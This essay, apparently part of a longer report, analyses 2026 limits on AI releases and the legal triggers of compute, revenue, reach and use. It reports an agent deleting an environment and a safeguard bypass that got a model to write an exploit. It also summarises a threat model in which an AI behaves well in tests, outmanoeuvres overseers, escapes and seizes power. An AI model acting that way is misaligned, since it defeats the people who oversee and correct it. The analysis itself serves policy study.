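Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The company added that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now held the work back. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, all of which had to meet security requirements (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic also dropped a confidentiality rule so that partners could publish what they found. This helped organisations outside the group, which otherwise relied on their suppliers for patches.

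Restricting access to a model that can find software flaws gives defenders time to fix them before attackers get a similar model, and how much this helps depends on how fast the defenders work. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and press reports described the two models as comparable at finding and exploiting flaws. In those eleven weeks, a hypothetical software company with 1,000 serious flaws that can fix 50 a week would fix 550. Attackers who then get a similar model can look for the other 450. If the company could fix 100 a week, it would have fixed them all.

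Giving more organisations access spreads the benefit but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting someone unauthorised use its access. A group of 50 would then have a 22% chance of at least one leak in a given year, and a group of 200 would have a 63% chance. This risk is a good reason for entry requirements, though one stolen account may not be a disaster if Anthropic notices it quickly.

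Nobody has measured how many break-ins the restriction prevented. It did not stop the attackers behind the rise in autumn 2026, who mostly used cheaper models, and banks were still hurrying to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Still, the case that it reduced harm is stronger than for most limits on AI models, because the selected group could use the extra time to repair flaws. If everyone had received the model in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the people repairing those same flaws.

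### A withdrawal and a delay

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both use the same model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

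The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the withdrawal did almost nothing to prevent the attack in the report, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The government gave no detailed reasons in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

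The episode did lead to a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in the report more than 99% of the time, and it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. That trade-off comes with any attempt to bar a use, and it can be steep when misuse is rare. Suppose a model gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers:

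| Setting of the classifier | Attackers' requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | 100,000 |

The stricter setting stops nine more dangerous requests a day but also blocks 90,000 more innocent ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine could help someone shut down a hospital, but it may not be if all nine people could get the same answer elsewhere. Anthropic limited the disruption by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose request looked suspicious got a weaker answer instead of none.

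The more people have built on a system, the more its withdrawal hurts them. One user, writing in *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, learned from a banner mid-session that Fable 5 was gone, and had to work out what had broken and how much depended on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that controls of this kind can also cover internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model automatically. Nobody has published a total for the losses, but they were probably modest, because Anthropic's other models kept working and few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The same order a year after launch could have disrupted far more work.

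On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. It planned to release the model broadly within weeks. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026).

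Withholding a model seems to cause less harm than removing one already in use. A company that never had GPT-5.6 missed some benefit, but nothing it ran stopped working. The user who lost Fable 5 considers withholding the worse failure for people who run systems, because it leaves no error message and they cannot plan for it. The stronger objection to withholding GPT-5.6 is that nobody had published the criteria for approval, the length of the preview or a way to appeal, and that approved companies gained an advantage over their competitors.

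It is also unclear how much anyone learned from the preview. If each of the 20 companies had 1,000 staff who used the model 20 times a day, they would use it three million times in seven and a half days, enough to expect a one-in-a-million fault to appear. But OpenAI and the government were mainly worried about deliberate attacks, which approved companies are very unlikely to attempt. No published finding from the preview explains what changed before the wider release.

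### Anthropic's pause, and what it leaves running

In November 2026 Anthropic limited its own releases without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

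The six weeks in Johnson's headline apply to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. The release pause is a separate measure and has no published end date. Customers can keep using the models they already have, so the pause does not cut anyone off as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did. It is too recent for anyone to know whether it has prevented misuse. Its effect will depend partly on competitors, because an attacker who cannot get a new Claude model may get one as good from another company.

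A release pause also does nothing about the risks of a model that staff keep using inside the company. To address this, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a 14-day wait before every such step would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes as a legal rule, would delay it by about two months. The pretraining delay alone would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These forecasts come from a model of an unprecedented process, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain.

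### The argument against delaying public release

The same group had already published a more basic objection in July 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes the case that holding a model back from the public can increase the danger if the company keeps using it. The author is concerned above all with two disasters: an AI that seizes power for goals of its own, and a small group of people who seize power with an AI's help. The argument runs as follows:

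1. A company's staff use a new model for AI research before the public has it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor, and so influences what goals the successor has.
3. If the successor is able and inclined to seize control, it may do so only after its release. By then a safety check is likely to come too late. The successor could behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful.
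4. Delaying the release therefore leaves the decisive step, the internal use, untouched.
5. Meanwhile the public sees only weaker models. Governments and outside researchers understand less about what is coming, the company has abilities nobody else has, and society goes without uses that might help it cope, such as better safety research.

The author concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can automate most AI research, the author would have companies release each one before using it for their own research, which reverses the usual order.

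How much a delay matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles in capability, on some agreed measure, every D months, and the public gets each model L months late. The internal model is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the public one. With a four-month delay and a doubling every four months, it is twice as capable. If research speeds up and capability doubles every month, the same delay makes it 16 times as capable. A delay that seems harmless now could leave the public far behind when it most needs to understand what companies have.

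The second and third steps are the most speculative, since nobody has observed a model passing its goals to a successor in this way. The fifth step doesn't depend on them, because a government that has never seen what a model can do will regulate it badly whether or not the model has goals of its own.

Misuse is the most serious objection, and the author accepts that delay probably reduces it over weeks and months. The author finds the effect unclear over one to five years, because public use reveals risks and lets many more people build defences, and expects delay to be harmful over longer periods. The balance may also differ by field. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders, whereas refusing to look for software flaws hinders the people who fix them.

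Supporters of restricting access to trusted groups can reply that defenders should always have somewhat stronger models than the public, so that every attack would meet a stronger defence. The author thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term. But it would cost companies a lot of revenue, and if one company released its strongest model anyway, the public and attackers would suddenly have a model far beyond anything they had prepared for.

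The author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe from a model at that level was quite low. That standard leaves out thousands of smaller break-ins that would be catastrophic only for the companies and hospitals affected. Project Glasswing looks much more reasonable once these are counted. The author also thinks that giving access to a few selected outsiders misses most of the benefits of a public release, but later events count somewhat against this. Britain's AI Security Institute discovered in July how Mythos 5 behaved towards real targets, while only selected organisations could use the model, and anyone could read about the findings afterwards.

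The author raises some of these doubts. Rivals can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up the whole field, which the author calls "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Delaying release might also be a first step towards slowing development. The author is "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good.

By this argument's standard, Anthropic's November measures are lopsided. The company holds new models back from its own capabilities research for two weeks, and from the public until the classifiers are ready. If the public wait lasts months, the gap between internal and public access will widen even with both limits in force.

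### Which limits suit which harms?

| Limit | Harm it can reduce | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout | Common faults that users notice quickly | Rare or slow faults, and those that need heavy traffic |
| Restricted group | Misuse by strangers | Members' mistakes, leaks, and the developer's own use |
| Barred uses or places | Known dangers in a setting that software or police can recognise | Dangers nobody has thought of, and users who disguise their requests |
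| Usage caps | Damage that builds up action by action | A single ruinous action, and attackers with many accounts |
| Withdrawal | Faults that do harm as long as the system runs | Damage already done, and copies that people have downloaded |

Caps are the least discussed of these, and for agents they may be among the most useful. Suppose an agent starts deleting customers' records by mistake, 1,000 a minute, and staff take half an hour to notice. It destroys 30,000 records. If the company's software limits the agent to ten deletions a minute, it destroys only 300, even with the same model and the same delay. A cap would not have helped Amazon's engineers in December 2025, when their agent deleted a whole environment, unless it also blocked any single action that large.

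All five limits can work with little data when a fault is common. If even one in five Robodebt demands was wrong, checking 14 at random against payslips would have had a 95% chance of finding an error. The Australian government could have tried the scheme in one town and learned within weeks that averaging did not work, but officials who ignored legal advice might have ignored that result too.

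## Should legal duties depend on compute, revenue or reach?

Officials may obey a legal duty to run a trial even if they would ignore its results. But lawmakers have to decide who owes such a duty before they know which systems will do harm, so they choose a trigger, a measurable fact about a system or its developer that brings the duty into force. They choose it based on where they expect harm to come from and who they think can afford to comply.

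### The triggers in current laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if a model poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses this risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The Commission estimates that this much training costs tens of millions of euros. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

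The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what officials must consider, including the number of registered end-users. They must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Compute therefore triggers duties by default, while reach does so only if officials decide to designate the model. The Act also defines systemic risk in terms of capability, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues for the Commission's research centre. This definition is hard to apply to a widely used model with mediocre capabilities.

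Annex III of the EU AI Act separately lists uses that are high-risk regardless of compute or reach. Its eight areas include critical infrastructure, employment, policing and migration, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the duties on high-risk systems, but lawmakers have since allowed more time, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

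The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, bases its strictest duties on reach. They apply to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

California and New York base duties on both compute and revenue. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of such models must publish basic information when they release them and report critical safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes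 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control. Harm that builds up over thousands of conversations or benefit decisions does not count, however large the total. Even the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 probably fell short of California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was injured and the known damage was small. The break-in would have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

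### Four systems and the rules that apply to them

Imagine four systems that all operate in the EU, California and New York:

- A hobbyist's agent sorts her email, using a model she pays for by the month.
- Two million people run a free agent program on their own computers, with models from various companies. The volunteers who wrote it earn nothing.
- A government uses a simple algorithm to set home-care hours for 8,000 people.
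- A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations serves only 300 of its developer's own researchers. The developer earns $10 billion a year from older models.

| Trigger | Hobbyist's agent | Viral open-source tool | Benefits algorithm | Internal frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: 10^25 operations | No | No | No | Over the threshold, but the duties are unclear |
| AI Act: 10,000 business users | No | No | No | No |
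| AI Act: high-risk uses | No | Only if intended for a listed use | Yes, if it counts as AI | No |
| Digital Services Act: 45 million users | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE: 10^26 operations and $500 million | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the rules covers a hobbyist's agent, which is reasonable if her mistakes can hurt only her. They also miss a viral tool like OpenClaw, because it is not a model, has no revenue and keeps no register of users. That gap is harder to defend now that so many copies of OpenClaw have been exposed. Röttger and colleagues would not count people who host a model only for themselves, and they reject downloads as a measure because downloads don't show how many people use a model in a given month.

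Only the rule on uses applies to the benefits algorithm. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists a system that allocates limited home-care hours as an example of a high-risk use, which closely matches the Arkansas case. But the AI Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only follow rules people wrote. A program that had learned its scoring from past cases would meet this definition, but Robodebt's averaging formula almost certainly would not. The rule on uses best reflects how much people depend on a system, yet it could miss one of the most harmful systems on record.

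Laws in California and New York cover a model used only by 300 researchers at the company that developed it. The developer must include internal use in its risk plan and send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. EU law is less clear. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that does not extend to models with systemic risk, and its *General FAQ* adds that developers must notify the Commission while they are developing such a model. But the Act also exempts research before release, which may cover the researchers' use of this model.

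### Compute

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so duties can begin before anyone has used the model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that, among models of the same type, training compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to measure and verify. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that training also requires scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track.

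The correlation between training compute and capability has weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, discusses a California bill that would have used a training threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, which did better by reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

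A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse measure of capability as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below the EU's as well. As compute gets cheaper, more developers who are far from the frontier will also cross the threshold. The Commission can change its number to correct for this, but no single number will suit both a large model and a hundred small ones working together.

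Developers and regulators can disagree about which operations count toward a compute threshold. California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention generating data or failed training runs. If a developer spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on training a model and 0.4 × 10^26 on generating data for it, the model is above the law's threshold only if both count.

### Revenue

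Revenue appears in company accounts, so a regulator can check it without understanding the technology. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a $500 million revenue threshold does that. The threshold is based more on which companies can afford to comply than on which are likely to cause harm.

Revenue would be a poor predictor of harm. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model and use it internally, and California would not require a risk plan. New York's original law would have covered this company because it applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York replaced that spending test with a revenue test.

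Revenue thresholds also exempt companies that may face the most financial pressure. Character.AI's revenue peaked at the equivalent of about $64 million a year, an eighth of the threshold. In Rose's study of airlines, the link between low profits and accidents seemed strongest at small carriers. A company's small size is not evidence that its product is safe, though a small company may still need an exemption to survive.

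### Reach

Reach measures how many people are exposed to a system, which the incident databases don't record. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report each month how many people sent a model more than a set number of requests. They accept that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but argue that it turns small biases into large effects. For example, a chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question may barely affect any one user but still shift a country's opinion.

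A model's users are hard to count when other companies build on it. A developer may see only one business customer when a million people use that customer's app. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that the app's operator also report how many users it has, and accept that some people would be counted twice.

A law that relies on reach also takes effect late. The Digital Services Act averages a service's monthly users over six months. If a service doubles every month, that average is only about a third of its current number of users, so it would have about 137 million users by the time its average reached the threshold of 45 million. The Commission must then designate the service, and the strictest duties apply four months later. Even then, the duties don't guarantee safety, since X was already subject to them when Grok began to make sexualised images.

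### Use

Lists of high-risk uses come closest to measuring how much people depend on a system. They cover an office that can cut someone's care, even if its software is simple and it serves few people. They also put duties on the organisation that uses the system, which is often better placed than the developer to offer an appeal or keep a fallback.

The cost is a long series of judgements about borderline cases. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) devote about six pages to public benefits alone. In *Essential Services*, the Commission treats these systems differently:

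| System that helps a benefits office | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an application | Yes |
| Chatbot that answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Program that flags applications for possible fraud | Yes |
| Program that summarises medical reports for the case handler | Exempt |
| Program that decides which official should assess an application | Outside the list |

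Summaries are exempt on the assumption that the case handler will review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. British officials' handling of the English-test results is a reason to doubt that such checks always work. If a summary leaves out a patient's epilepsy, a busy official may never learn of it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that these laws also burden harmless uses. A Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected access to a job. They argue that the bill could have covered a small firm advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. They add that users can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

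### Should the law regulate companies?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than particular models or uses. In their example, the duties apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than individual models, partly because some risks do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might each be safe alone but dangerous together. Regulating companies also avoids having to define a "new" model when developers constantly adjust old ones. If dangerous capabilities triggered the rules, developers would have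 a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does. Drugs, by contrast, seldom change after leaving the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to basing legal duties on a company's spending. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and the rules would cover so few firms that evasion would be obvious. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer, though they think the largest firms would still need rules of their own. The California Legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require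 another law. Many of the attackers behind the rise in autumn 2026 used cheap open models, which suggests that this problem has begun, at least for ordinary cybercrime.

Röttger and colleagues give a different reason to doubt company size as a trigger for legal duties: a small provider can serve a great many people. A rule for the biggest spenders would also not cover a benefits office that uses a narrow system. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't intend their proposal to cover either case, since it concerns only frontier risks and leaves narrow systems to other laws.

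A later proposal in Lawfare would have frontier developers belong to an industry body that sets legally binding rules under government supervision. Critics fear that the companies would control the body or that its rules would be stifling.

### Matching triggers to harms

To address a single catastrophic act by a very capable model, legal duties have to apply before release, so they can't depend on reach. Applying them to developers who meet either a compute threshold or a research spending threshold would cover more developers than using one threshold alone. California and New York impose their main duties only on developers who meet both of their conditions, so each added condition exempts more developers. Under either approach, the duties have to cover internal use, or they would miss the kind of model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

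For wrong decisions by a powerful office, legal duties should depend on a list of uses, and the list works better if it covers hand-written formulas. Hoffmann's finding that simple systems often do harm supports such a list much more than it supports a compute threshold. For small harms spread over millions of people, such as flattery or political bias, reach is the best basis for duties, perhaps with a low threshold for reporting user numbers and a higher one for costly duties.

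The scale of an outage depends on how many organisations would stop working without the supplier, which none of the triggers in the table measures. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out models in critical settings such as hospitals and banks. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance come closer, because they let regulators designate a technology supplier as critical after considering how far financial firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. No similar test fits the viral open-source tool, since its volunteers could not carry out a bank supplier's duties and may not know who depends on it.

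Officials could decide case by case instead of using fixed triggers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". Discretion lets officials weigh capability, reach and dependence together, but developers can't plan for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply them consistently.

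California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions. SB 53 requires it to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested groups, and whether a definition is simple, checkable by outsiders and clear to developers in advance. These criteria favour compute and revenue over reach and use. The department must also assess recent evidence, but the law doesn't require it to consider how well a threshold predicts harm.
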